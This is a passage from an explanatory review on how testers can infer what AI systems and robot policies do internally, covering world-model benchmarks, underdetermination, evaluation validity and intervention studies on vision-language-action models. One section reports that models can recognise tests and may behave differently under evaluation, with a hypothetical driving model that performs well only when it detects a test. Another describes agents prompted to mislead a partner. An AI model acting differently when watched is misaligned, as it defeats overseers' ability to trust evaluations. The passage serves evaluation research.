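In a third kind of test, the experimenter assigns a way of reasoning and checks whether behaviour follows from it. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put two simulated agents in a room with two similar boxes, and only one agent knows which box holds a reward. Over ten rounds, the informed agent moves, looks around, shows facial expressions and occasionally answers a question. The other agent gets whichever box it is closer to at the end.

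The informed agent's prompt tells it to help or hinder the other agent and sets its level of reasoning. At the lower level, it acts on its own preferences without considering what the other agent will infer. At the higher level, it represents the other agent's beliefs and tries to influence them. The other agent is predicted to find the reward in every condition except the one where the informed agent hinders at the higher level and is expected to mislead it. Each model played 50 trials in each of the four conditions.

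None of the vision-language models reliably changed its behaviour to suit the assigned level. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, should have moved towards the reward in one of the two hindering conditions and misdirected in the other. It moved towards the reward in both, scoring 0.82 and 0.72 on a scale where a negative score means misdirection. A larger InternVL model gave clear signals when it was supposed to help, but its partner's choices were almost unrelated to them.

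PCM-LLM, a hybrid system with a separate module for reasoning about beliefs, did produce the predicted outcomes, but possibly not through the predicted process. When it was supposed to deceive its partner, its movement and gaze still pointed mostly towards the reward, and the partner tended to choose the other box. The researchers had predicted that it would give misleading signals, but the partner may instead have learned to distrust an opponent.

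It is also hard to tell at which step the other models failed. A model may never have formed the belief it was assigned, or it may have formed it but not acted on it. Asking the agent in each trial what its partner now believes would help to separate these cases. The prompt also described the spatial layout in words, and in the two models that Yan and colleagues tested with a blank image, the outcomes hardly changed. They used a single scenario and had no human players for comparison. They tested only open models of up to 15 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about the strongest current systems.

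### A stage that nobody prints

Some claimed steps never appear as text, so a tester cannot overwrite them without blocking or changing pathways inside the network. For example, a developer may say that a robot has a world model of its kitchen, meaning that it has learned what each drawer holds and what happens when someone turns a tap. The tester can instead give the robot tasks that would be difficult without this knowledge.

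Success at a rewarded task is poor evidence of a world model, because the system may have learned only the actions that earn the reward. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, therefore separate learning from testing in a protocol called WorldTest:

1. The tester describes the kind of test to come, but not its details.
2. The system explores an environment without any reward. It may reset the environment as often as it likes and decides when to stop.
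3. The tester changes the environment and sets a goal.
4. The system acts in the changed environment, and only its behaviour counts towards the score.

Formally, the tester applies a function τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H), where M is the original environment, ξ the hidden details of the test, M′ the changed environment, R the scoring rule and H the number of steps allowed. A system doesn't have to express its knowledge as a map, a program or a sentence, so the same test works for people and machines.

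The researchers built 43 small grid worlds with moving coloured objects and set three tasks in each, 129 in total. In the first task, the system fills in hidden parts of the final picture in a sequence. In the second, it reports when the rules of the world changed. In the third, it produces a series of actions that brings the grid to a given state. In the mug robot's kitchen, the equivalents would be inferring what is in a closed drawer, noticing that a tap has stopped working, and reaching the mug by a route nobody had asked for during exploration.

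Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five frontier models, and the people did substantially better. However, the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, which is higher than the average participant's score. The researchers chose it to represent someone who takes the task seriously.

An earlier version of the study compared how people and three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, explored. People used about an eighth of their distinct actions to reset the world and another eighth to wait and watch. No model used more than 11.5% for the two together. The models also tended to keep to the rules they had inferred during exploration, even when they recognised that what they saw in the test contradicted those rules. Using more computation improved scores in 25 of the 43 worlds.

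A poor score can come from weak exploration, a weak model of the world or a failure to revise that model. The tester can remove differences in exploration by giving every system the same recording of someone else's exploration before the test. A good score can also have more than one explanation, despite a theorem that links general competence to having a world model. The language models received the full history of their exploration as text, so a language model could pass some tests by looking up what had followed a similar action. To rule this out, the tester needs situations unlike any in the history, such as one that combines two objects the system has only seen apart.

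## What a pass or a fail leaves undecided

Suppose the mug robot finds the mug wherever it stands, follows a swapped picture to the wrong counter, and brings the bowl when someone asks for the bowl. Its developer could still be wrong about how it does these things. Philosophers call the problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. The argument has four steps:

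1. A test has a finite number of scenarios, and its results record what the system did in those scenarios only.
2. For any finite set of results, we can describe another process that would have produced the same results but would behave differently in some scenario that nobody ran.
3. The results alone therefore can't show which process the system uses, however well the tester built the scenarios.
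4. Even a complete record of behaviour in every possible scenario would leave some choices open. One program can add two numbers by counting up and another by working in columns, and they will always give the same answers.

Random sampling helps testers estimate how often a robot would fail in untested scenarios. If a tester draws 300 kitchens at random and the robot passes in all of them, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a robot with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. But this holds only for kitchens from the same generator. If the generator always puts the mug on a counter, the 300 passes don't show how the robot would handle mugs on shelves. Sampling also can't distinguish between two processes that produce the same behavior.

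### The lookup-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write out every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour and store them in a machine. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but only by searching a list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it comes about.

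A robot could work in the same way, with a stored movement for every possible sequence of camera images. The usual reply is that nobody could build it. Even a camera with 64 pixels, each black or white, can produce 2⁶⁴ different images, so there are about 10⁹⁶ possible sequences of five images, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block accepted that his machine might be physically impossible. He needed it only to be conceivable, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

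The reply works for a tester, who is asking about an actual machine. A robot that copes with many unfamiliar scenes can't be looking up each one, so it must be using some regularity that covers many scenes at once, though not necessarily the one the developer has in mind. For example, the short rule "stop for any dark patch on the floor" covers an enormous number of images. If the test scenarios are public, however, a system needs to memorise only those, and a thousand scenarios of 20 movements each take up 20,000 entries.

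Each new kind of variation makes it harder for such a rule to keep working. A rule that still leads the system to the mug when the mug's colour, position, lighting and surroundings all change must depend on something closely tied to the mug. With enough variation, behaviour does begin to limit what could be happening inside the system.

### When competence requires a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved one such limit. They showed that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that someone who can only query the agent can recover this model. The proof rests on these assumptions:

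- The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the full state, and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its failure rate.

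The recovered model consists of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For n greater than 1, the error of each estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of one half, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.10 when a perfect agent has goals of depth 51. The bound is the same for an agent with a failure rate of 90% and goals of depth 501, so long tasks reveal a lot even when the agent usually fails at them. Rare events are easier to miss. If a grip fails once in a hundred attempts, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even a perfect agent might not have learned that the grip ever fails.

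The recovery method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a tester could ask a robot either to turn left and then make at most k successful grips in its next 20 attempts, or to turn right and then make more than k. The first turn shows which outcome the robot's policy treats as more likely. If grips succeed 70% of the time, a perfect agent turns right for every k up to 13 and left from 14 upwards. The tester can estimate from this switch that the success rate is about 0.65 to 0.70, without looking inside the robot or watching it grip anything.

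Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem is less helpful for the mug robot than its title suggests. A kitchen where mugs can break violates the theorem's assumptions, because the robot can't make a broken mug whole again. Also, few robot tests include goals with dozens of ordered subgoals. Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, even optimal ones. A test that shows a picture and scores the next movement is much closer to that case.

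They also state that their theorem proves that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof applies to any architecture, so it would apply to a lookup table with an entry for every history and goal. A model of the world could be recovered from the table's entries, but the table would produce each action by lookup, without using that model. The theorem therefore can't establish stage dependence.

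### A world model without sight

The theorem assumes that the agent receives the true state of the world, so it does not cover perception. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption and also allowed agents that choose at random. The agent's failure rate must now be below one half, and the error bound is looser, but the result otherwise holds, even in an environment where every state produces the same observation.

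Such an agent is in effect blind, but it can still achieve its goal because, as Cifuentes explains, the goals in the proof refer to the real states of the world and set no time limit. The agent can wander at random until it reaches the right place, and it may not know that it has succeeded. It needs knowledge only for the first step, when it chooses the more probable of two outcomes. A robot with a broken camera could make that choice correctly if its training had somehow given it the right probabilities.

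An agent that is competent in this sense must therefore know how the world works, but it need not perceive what is happening in it. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations instead of real states, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Blanking a robot's camera is still a much better test of whether the robot uses it.

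### The same behaviour, different choices later

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent has a world model and chooses whatever is best according to that model, though a sceptic would dispute this. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where people have observed it. Even under these assumptions, its behaviour in that environment may not reveal what it will do elsewhere.

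Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is at either level A or level B. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level. A doctor then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level A. The table, calculated from the example's equations, compares two world models the system might have.

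| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, blood pressure at level A | 50% | 100% |
| Observed, blood pressure at level B | 33% | 33% |
| With the second drug, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, according to the other model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the observed results perfectly, but they lead to opposite treatments for the new patients. Patients whose blood pressure is naturally at level A may differ from the others in fitness or habits, and the observations don't show how people without those traits would respond if a drug put them at level A. An observer can't tell which model the system has until someone tries the second drug.

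Bellot and colleagues also derive the conditions under which an observer can rule out a decision in advance. This is easier when the new condition was already common in the original environment, or when the observer has watched the agent in several environments. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

These limits are compatible with the theorem about competent agents, because the two results concern different kinds of generalisation. An agent can pursue any goal in one environment by knowing which events follow its actions, without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Richens and colleagues give this as a reason why adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. So a tester who gives the mug robot a hundred different errands in the same kitchen learns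 less than they might expect. Some runs should change how the kitchen works, for example by wiring a light switch to a different lamp.

### When experiments can identify a goal

Goals raise a similar problem, but the experimenter can do more about it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a place marked x. It may value only x, or it may also value a place y and pass through it whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. The agent's behaviour in this maze fits both explanations. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's behaviour shows that it does value y. In another maze, it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

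Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and prove that experiments can remove it if the experimenter controls what every action leads to. With 16 places, this takes about 15 experiments. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of places. Each round halves the candidates, so four rounds identify the place the agent values most, and four more identify the one it values least. The agent then chooses between staying where it is and a gamble between the best and worst places. The experimenter adjusts the odds over about seven rounds to find the value of every remaining place to within 1% of the full range.

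Some ambiguity always remains. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but this ambiguity is harmless because the incentives stay the same. A more serious problem is that an agent with no preferences may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that wants the mug. The method also assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, however strange. A trained robot may instead get confused in a kitchen with rearranged physics, unlike the maze-running agents, which had misgeneralised goals but were not confused.

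If we assume that an agent is pursuing a goal, experiments can identify which one, but they can't establish that it is pursuing one at all. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that an analyst using theorems that fit beliefs and desires to behaviour may be able to fit both to an agent that moves purely at random.

### Why failure does not prove absence

A failed test has several possible explanations too. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction between competence and performance to AI. A system may have an ability that some unrelated limit prevents it from showing, so Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines have to give both a fair chance. For instance, tiny changes to an image can make a network mislabel it without fooling people, but this may be because human eyes can't resolve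 the changes.

For the mug robot, the unrelated limit might be a weak gripper, an oddly worded instruction or a camera image shrunk until the mug disappears. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin account for such cases in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. A failure then counts against the capability only if the model was trying and no unrelated limit prevented it from succeeding.

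It isn't obvious what trying means for a robot. In practice, testers can reword the request, add worked examples, allow more computing time or train the model further on the task, though further training may create the ability instead of revealing it. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) draw on Harding and Sharadin to argue that a report should identify the exact system, including its version and any fine-tuning, and the background conditions, such as the settings, tools and limits on use. "The robot can't find hidden mugs" would then become "this version did not find them with this prompt and this camera".

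We can calculate how much a pass or a failure should change a tester's mind. A test's sensitivity is the share of systems with the ability that pass, and its specificity is the share of systems without the ability that fail. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and the tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the robot has the ability. A pass raises that probability to 92%, while a failure lowers it from 50% to only 30%, because 40% of able systems also fail. A second, independent failure lowers it to 15%, but if a dim lamp caused both failures, the second is no further evidence.

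### When people supplied the behaviour

A test's specificity can fall sharply if the system has learned from people. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who study animal minds, call this the gaming problem in *What Has Feelings?* (2023), where their concern is sentience. If a crab tends a wound, that is some evidence of pain, because crabs haven't learned from human descriptions of how creatures in pain behave. A language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing about pain, so it can produce the expected words whether or not it feels anything, even if nobody intended to deceive.

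The same problem affects claims about perception and planning. People who steer a robot arm to record demonstrations tend to pause and turn its camera towards an object before reaching for it. A policy trained on those recordings may reproduce the pause and the turn without using anything the camera then shows, but it would still seem to an observer to look before it acts. Language models' training data probably also includes descriptions of hidden-object experiments with infants, including which cup the infant should choose.

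In the warehouse example, a pass multiplied the odds in favour of seeing by 19 (0.95/0.05), because a cart using a rival process passed only 5% of the time. If imitation alone produces a pass 80% of the time, the factor falls to about 1.2 (0.95/0.80). A tester can recover some of the lost evidence by using scenarios whose right answer people have never demonstrated or described, such as an invented rule about which of two meaningless symbols marks the occupied cup. The pause before reaching should count as evidence only if changing the camera's input during the pause changes the reach.

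Developers of small systems can be more thorough and leave the behaviour out of the training data. One proposed test of machine consciousness takes this approach, checking whether an AI system kept in isolation spontaneously starts to use concepts of inner experience. Developers who train a model on much of the internet can't be sure they have removed every relevant example.

### Systems that recognise a test

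Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may then act differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models and people were both better at recognising tests in which an AI agent carried out a task than tests in the form of a chat. This is a problem for scenario tests, because most of them give an agent a task.

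A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted and behave differently. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment, and warns that this makes testing before release less reliable.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a driving model recognises 80% of simulated scenes as tests and brakes correctly in 99% of them, but brakes correctly in only 70% of the scenes it takes for real. Its measured success rate is about 93% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 70%). On real roads, where it takes every scene for real, its success rate is 70%. Running more simulations would make the tester more confident in the 93% figure without bringing it closer to 70%.

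Testers can check whether a system acts differently in tests than in normal use by holding the task fixed and varying the signs that it is artificial, such as the rendering style, round-number coordinates or a prompt that mentions evaluation. If success depends on these signs, the score doesn't carry over to normal use. The system may be reacting to unfamiliar images rather than recognizing a test, so testers should also check whether its written reasoning mentions one. A mention is useful evidence of recognition, but its absence proves little, because written reasoning need not reflect the process behind the action. A small policy that maps pixels to joint movements has probably learned no concept of a test, although it can still respond differently to simulated images.

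### The view that the pattern is the capacity

Some philosophers would say that much of this worry is misplaced. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that saying someone has an ability or a belief is largely saying what they would do in various circumstances, not describing a hidden process behind their behavior. Daniel Dennett held a related view. In an example that Bellot and colleagues take from this tradition, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful for predicting what bears might do as the climate changes, and it requires no discovery about the bear's brain.

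On this view, a robot that would find the mug under any reasonable change of place, light or wording has the capacity to find mugs by sight, and asking whether it "really" perceives them adds nothing. The view suits many claims about AI systems. Input dependence and goal dependence are claims about how the action would change if the image or the instruction changed, so a broad enough pattern of behaviour makes them true. The same goes for awareness, understood as an ability in Meertens and colleagues' sense of reliable success across varied conditions.

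But the pattern includes what the system would do in untested scenarios, so a follower of Ryle still has to infer it from a finite sample. The medical example shows how that inference can fail even when an agent's beliefs about its familiar environment are perfect.

The view also doesn't cover claims about what happens between input and action. "The robot's written plan caused it to turn left" can be true of one robot and false of another that behaves identically. An engineer who wants to repair a fault, or prevent one by correcting the plan, needs to know whether the plan caused the action. Overwriting the plan and watching what the robot does is itself a behavioural test, as a defender of the view can reply. But the test intervenes on a part of the system, so a defender who relies on it concedes that the parts matter to the claim.

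### Validating a test without agreed cases

Testers normally measure a test's sensitivity and specificity by running it on systems known to have the property and on others known to lack it. Consciousness researchers seldom have such cases outside healthy adults. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) discusses three ways to validate a test despite this, and each has a counterpart for claims about perception and action.

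One way to justify a new test is to argue that it is a variant of one people already accept. Doctors take a patient's ability to follow commands as evidence of consciousness. In a newer version, a patient who can't move is asked to imagine playing tennis while a scanner records brain activity. The argument works for patients, but Bayne and colleagues consider it implausible to treat command-following as reliable evidence of consciousness in AI. A test's specificity depends on the population, so results from rats or infants can't establish the specificity of a hidden-cup test for a robot trained on human demonstrations.

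Researchers can also derive the test from a theory, but they take at least 22 theories of consciousness seriously, and most of these describe adult humans. This approach also risks circularity, because researchers need tests to decide which theory is right. Circularity is easier to avoid when testing claims about process, because a theory such as "the camera image determines where the arm goes" makes predictions that people can check without settling what perception is.

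Bayne and colleagues favour a third, gradual approach, which they compare to the history of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch and built thermometers that broadly agreed with those judgements. Later thermometers were good enough to correct them. For consciousness, researchers would begin with several tests that agree in healthy adults and apply them to neighbouring groups, such as sedated people or infants. They would then raise or lower their confidence in each test according to how well it agreed with the others, and move on to less familiar cases. The approach assumes that consciousness has a common underlying nature for the tests to converge on, and the ability to turn perception into goal-directed action may not have one.

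Testers of AI systems have an initial advantage because they can use reference agents like the warehouse carts as agreed cases. If a test passes nine of ten carts that rely on their camera and one of ten that count wheel turns, its estimated sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Testers would next try small trained networks whose workings researchers have largely traced, then larger ones. Confidence in the test should fall with each step away from the carts, and a commercial robot model with billions of parameters is many steps away.

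When one result can't settle the question, much of the evidence has to come from agreement between tests. That agreement is stronger evidence when the tests are unlikely to share a flaw. For example, a test that moves the mug and a test that blanks the camera could both mislead if they run in a simulator that also sends the mug's coordinates to the robot by another route and cuts them off whenever the camera is off. A physical trial would not share that flaw.

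When tests disagree, Bayne and colleagues recommend asking first whether the failed test suited the system, and then which result is more likely to be wrong. Suppose we want to know whether the mug robot uses its camera to locate mugs, and it follows a moved mug but fails to find a hidden one. The moved-mug test has a sensitivity of 90%, but the hidden-mug test has only 60%, since a robot that sees well may still have a poor memory. Both have a specificity of 95%. If the tester started with a probability of 50% that the robot uses its camera, the two results together raise it to about 88%, provided they are independent and the carts were a fair guide to the robot.

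## Looking inside the model to settle the question

Suppose a tester moves the mug to the far end of the counter, and the mug robot closes its gripper where the mug used to be. The network may have failed to locate the mug. It may have located the mug without that location affecting the arm. Or the mug's new position may have influenced the arm less than the remembered one did. The mistake looks the same in all three cases, but better vision would help only in the first. A researcher has to examine the network's computation or interfere with it to find out what went wrong.

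### What researchers can read and change

Most VLAs use a transformer, a type of network that treats its input as a sequence of tokens. A token can stand for a small patch of the camera image, a piece of a word in the instruction, or a movement the network is about to produce. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates these numbers in a series of layers.

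Attention is the step in which a token takes in information from other tokens. The network gives every other token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes in their information in those proportions. Researchers can display the weights as a map over the image. For the word "mug", the map might show high weights on the patches where the mug appears. The map shows where information could have come from, but not what later layers do with it.

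Probes, like those that recovered a map of the grid world, show that a model's activations contain some information, but that information may play no part in the action. A probe could probably tell from the mug robot's activations whether the kitchen light was on, even if the robot moved exactly the same way with the light off. The driving model that Cercola and colleagues tested collided with obstacles even though a classifier could detect them almost perfectly from the model's activations.

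Only an internal intervention can show that a piece of information affects the action. It works like overwriting a robot's stated plan, except that what the researcher changes doesn't have to be readable text.

### Recalling the scene or the instruction

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks in which a robot arm picks up a named grocery item and puts it in a basket. They made the two LIBERO-PRO changes described earlier, swapping the requested object with another or requesting a different object in the same scene. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a reach if that was on the requested object.

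The table shows where the arm should go under three explanations. In scene recall, a familiar scene triggers the movement that usually went with it. In instruction recall, the instruction triggers a movement to where the named object stood in training. In visual grounding, the network locates the named object in the current image and sends the arm there.

| Explanation | Object moved, same instruction | Same scene, different object requested |
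|---|---|---|
| Scene recall | The object's old place | The place where the scene's usual task sent the arm |
| Instruction recall | The object's old place | The place where the newly requested object stood in training |
| Visual grounding | The object's current place | The requested object's current place |

Changing the request can separate the two kinds of recall if the three predicted places differ, and Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which they did. Moving the object can't separate them, because the object's old place is also where the arm always went in that scene. The next table gives the number of runs that ended at each predicted place, and the few remaining runs ended elsewhere.

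| Model | Runs per test | Moved: old place | Moved: the object | New request: scene's usual place | New request: object's training place | New request: the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
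| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly kept doing the scene's usual task. The three π models mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. Their movements changed with the instruction, so a tester who checked only for a change would have concluded that they understood the request. But they reached the requested object in two of 600 runs.

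π0.5 was the only model that ever reached a moved object. It also followed the scene in 36 runs with a new request, so "instruction recall" describes its usual behaviour and not a fixed rule.

### Why 42 reaches became 29

In LIBERO's Object tasks, the requested object is always in one of two fixed places. In two of the five tasks, the swap moved it to the other place. The arm had often gone there during training on other tasks, so it could grasp the object by repeating a learned movement.

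Zhang and colleagues therefore used two counting rules. The looser rule counts every first close on the requested object, which gave 42 reaches. The stricter rule excludes those closes in the two doubtful tasks, which left 28, but keeps all 200 runs in the total. The researchers then repeated the test as the starting point for their internal experiments and got 43 reaches under the looser rule and 29 under the stricter one. So 42 and 29 differ mainly because of the counting rule, and by one reach because they come from two rounds of testing.

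The choice between the looser and stricter rules matters most for π0. In one experiment on the model's internals, the researchers stopped its image tokens from attending to the instruction, which should make a named object harder to find. π0 then reached the requested object 31 times under the looser rule, up from zero, but never under the stricter one. All 31 reaches were in the two doubtful tasks, and the arm went to that other place in 72 runs in total.

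### Attention that followed the object

To find out whether the models still located the named object, Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the object's name to the image patches that showed the object. They divided this by the average for the whole image. The main camera's image has 256 patches, so if attention were spread evenly, each patch would receive about 0.4% of it and score 1.

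Across nine moved objects, π0.5 scored 6.38. When the instruction named another object in the scene, the same patches scored 1.30, so the attention depended on the name and didn't simply go to conspicuous objects. π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA scored between 0.79 and 1.50. The researchers did not measure TurboVLA.

The three π models started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention does follow a moved object. Before the LIBERO training, π0 and π0-FAST had already lost this pattern, while π0.5 had kept it. The researchers trace the difference to the models' earlier training on robot data.

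π0.5's attention thus followed the moved object, yet its arm went to the old place in 121 of 200 runs. Two explanations fit this result. The new location might have had no effect on the arm, as in work by Jiang and colleagues that the paper cites, where the target's identity could be read from activations while the arm reached for something else. Or the new location might have influenced the arm, but usually less than the remembered place did.

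Behaviour alone couldn't separate these explanations, because both predict that the arm will mostly go to the old place. The occasional reaches suggest that vision had some influence, but they don't show whether that influence came through the object's name or some other feature of the picture.

### Blocking one route at a time

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement by two routes. Information from the instruction can pass through the image tokens to the action tokens, which lets the network combine the name in the instruction with what the camera shows. It can also pass directly to the action tokens. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the images or the instruction.

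Blocking the route through the image should reduce the number of reaches if π0.5 used the object's location to guide the arm, and should leave the number unchanged if it didn't. If the direct route was pulling the arm towards the old place, blocking that route should increase the number of reaches.

| Route blocked in π0.5 (200 runs each) | Reaches, stricter rule | Reaches, looser rule | Went to the old place |
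|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 43 | 119 |
| Through the image | 0 | 6 | 112 |
| Direct from the instruction | 64 | 104 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 11 | 86 |

Blocking the route through the image eliminated all 29 reaches, and so did hiding only the object's name from the image tokens. Blocking the direct route increased the number of reaches to 64. The location had therefore been guiding the arm, but the direct route had often overridden it. The same pattern appeared under the looser rule and in a repeat with 250 runs per condition.

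The researchers also checked that each block did only what they intended. For example, when they blocked the route through the image, reordering the words of the instruction did not change the image tokens.

Overriding by the instruction is only part of the explanation. With both routes blocked, no instruction could influence the movement, but the arm still went to the old place in 86 of 200 runs. That tendency must have come from the images, which suggests that π0.5 also recalls scenes to some extent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks don't fully separate grounding from recall. The direct route also isn't purely verbal, because the instruction tokens already contain information from the image.

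To test what the direct route carries, the researchers gave the image tokens the true instruction and the action tokens an instruction for a second object. In 16 of 50 runs of a task with orange juice, the arm went to where the second object had been during training. It never went there when the action tokens received the true instruction or none. The words on the direct route can therefore send the arm to a location learned in training.

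### Why familiar scenes hid the conflict

In the unchanged scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked. In the repeat, it reached the object in 249 of 250 runs with the direct route blocked and in 213 of 250 with the route through the image blocked. When an object is where it was in training, its position in the image matches its memorized position, so either route is usually enough to guide the arm there.

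A researcher who blocked the routes only in familiar scenes could have concluded that neither mattered much. Internal tests, like behavioural tests, therefore need scenarios in which the explanations predict different behaviour. Training left the conflict unresolved because it lacked such scenarios.

### Using the explanation to change the behaviour

If the explanation is right, strengthening the route through the image and weakening the direct one should improve π0.5 without retraining. The model produces its movements by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in ten steps. At each step, Zhang and colleagues calculated the adjustment v with nothing blocked, then subtracted the adjustment with a route blocked to get that route's contribution. This gives v_g for the name's effect through the image and v_d for the direct route. They then used

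v_new = v + 5·v_g − v_d

In an invented example, positive numbers move the arm towards the mug and negative ones move it towards where the mug used to be. If v is −2, v_g is 1 and v_d is −3, the new adjustment is −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, so the arm now moves towards the mug.

Across all ten Object tasks with moved objects, reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had tuned the two weights partly on these tasks, but reaches also rose from 18.2% to 42.5% in runs with tasks and starting positions they had not used for tuning.

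Another method, CAG, strengthens the effect of the whole instruction, and therefore both routes together. For the alphabet soup, it reduced the number of reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, as we would expect if part of the instruction's effect pulls the arm the wrong way.

π0.5 never reached the barbecue sauce after the swap, even with Zhang and colleagues' method. Attention from the sauce's name was not much stronger on the sauce than on other objects. The same mistake can therefore have different causes for different objects, even within one model.

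### Transplanting activations between runs

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), Grant, Zhao and Wang intervened more drastically on six architectures: five VLAs (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5) and ACT, a robot policy that takes no instructions. They recorded a model's activations while it completed task A, then wrote them into the same model at every time step while it ran with the scene and instruction for task B. The arm should reach for the soup in the new scene if the activations encoded something like "pick up the soup", and repeat its old path if they encoded a movement to a fixed position.

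The researchers measured whether the arm's movements were more like those of task A or task B, ignoring moments that were too close to classify. The movements were more like those of the transplanted task 99.6% of the time in π0.5, 99.8% in X-VLA and 96.4% in OpenVLA-OFT. When the researchers included the ambiguous moments, the rates for these three models ranged from 52.8% to 99.6%. ACT provided no evidence because the transplant had no effect on its movements.

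The measure chooses between two tasks, so we would expect a rate near 50% by chance. GR00T N1.5 scored 57.0% and SmolVLA 52.1%, but SmolVLA's figure is misleading because it averages two different interventions. Transplants into the part of the network that generates movements scored 78.6% and often sent the arm to the wrong place. Transplants into the vision-language part scored 25.6% and tended to make the arm stall.

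Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical arm, using two tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. With activations from the block task, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 runs in which the instruction was about the toy. With activations from the toy task, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs in which it had been told to stack. In 49 runs without a transplant, it never did the wrong task. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs with a transplant, the arm went to the recorded position, even if the gripper closed on empty air.

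Grant and colleagues conclude that the models store movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The transplant is weaker evidence for this than the numbers make it seem. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote the activations in the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements, so almost none of the network's own computation about the new scene could still affect the arm. The result shows that late activations specify a movement to a position, but not how the network chose that position. Without the transplant, the physical arm went to the displaced object, so the policy could take the object's position into account.

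### How much the instruction matters

Grant and colleagues got their clearer evidence about scene and instruction from a behavioural test, in which they ran the models with the correct instruction and with an empty one.

| Model | Object tasks, correct | Object tasks, empty | Goal tasks, correct | Goal tasks, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
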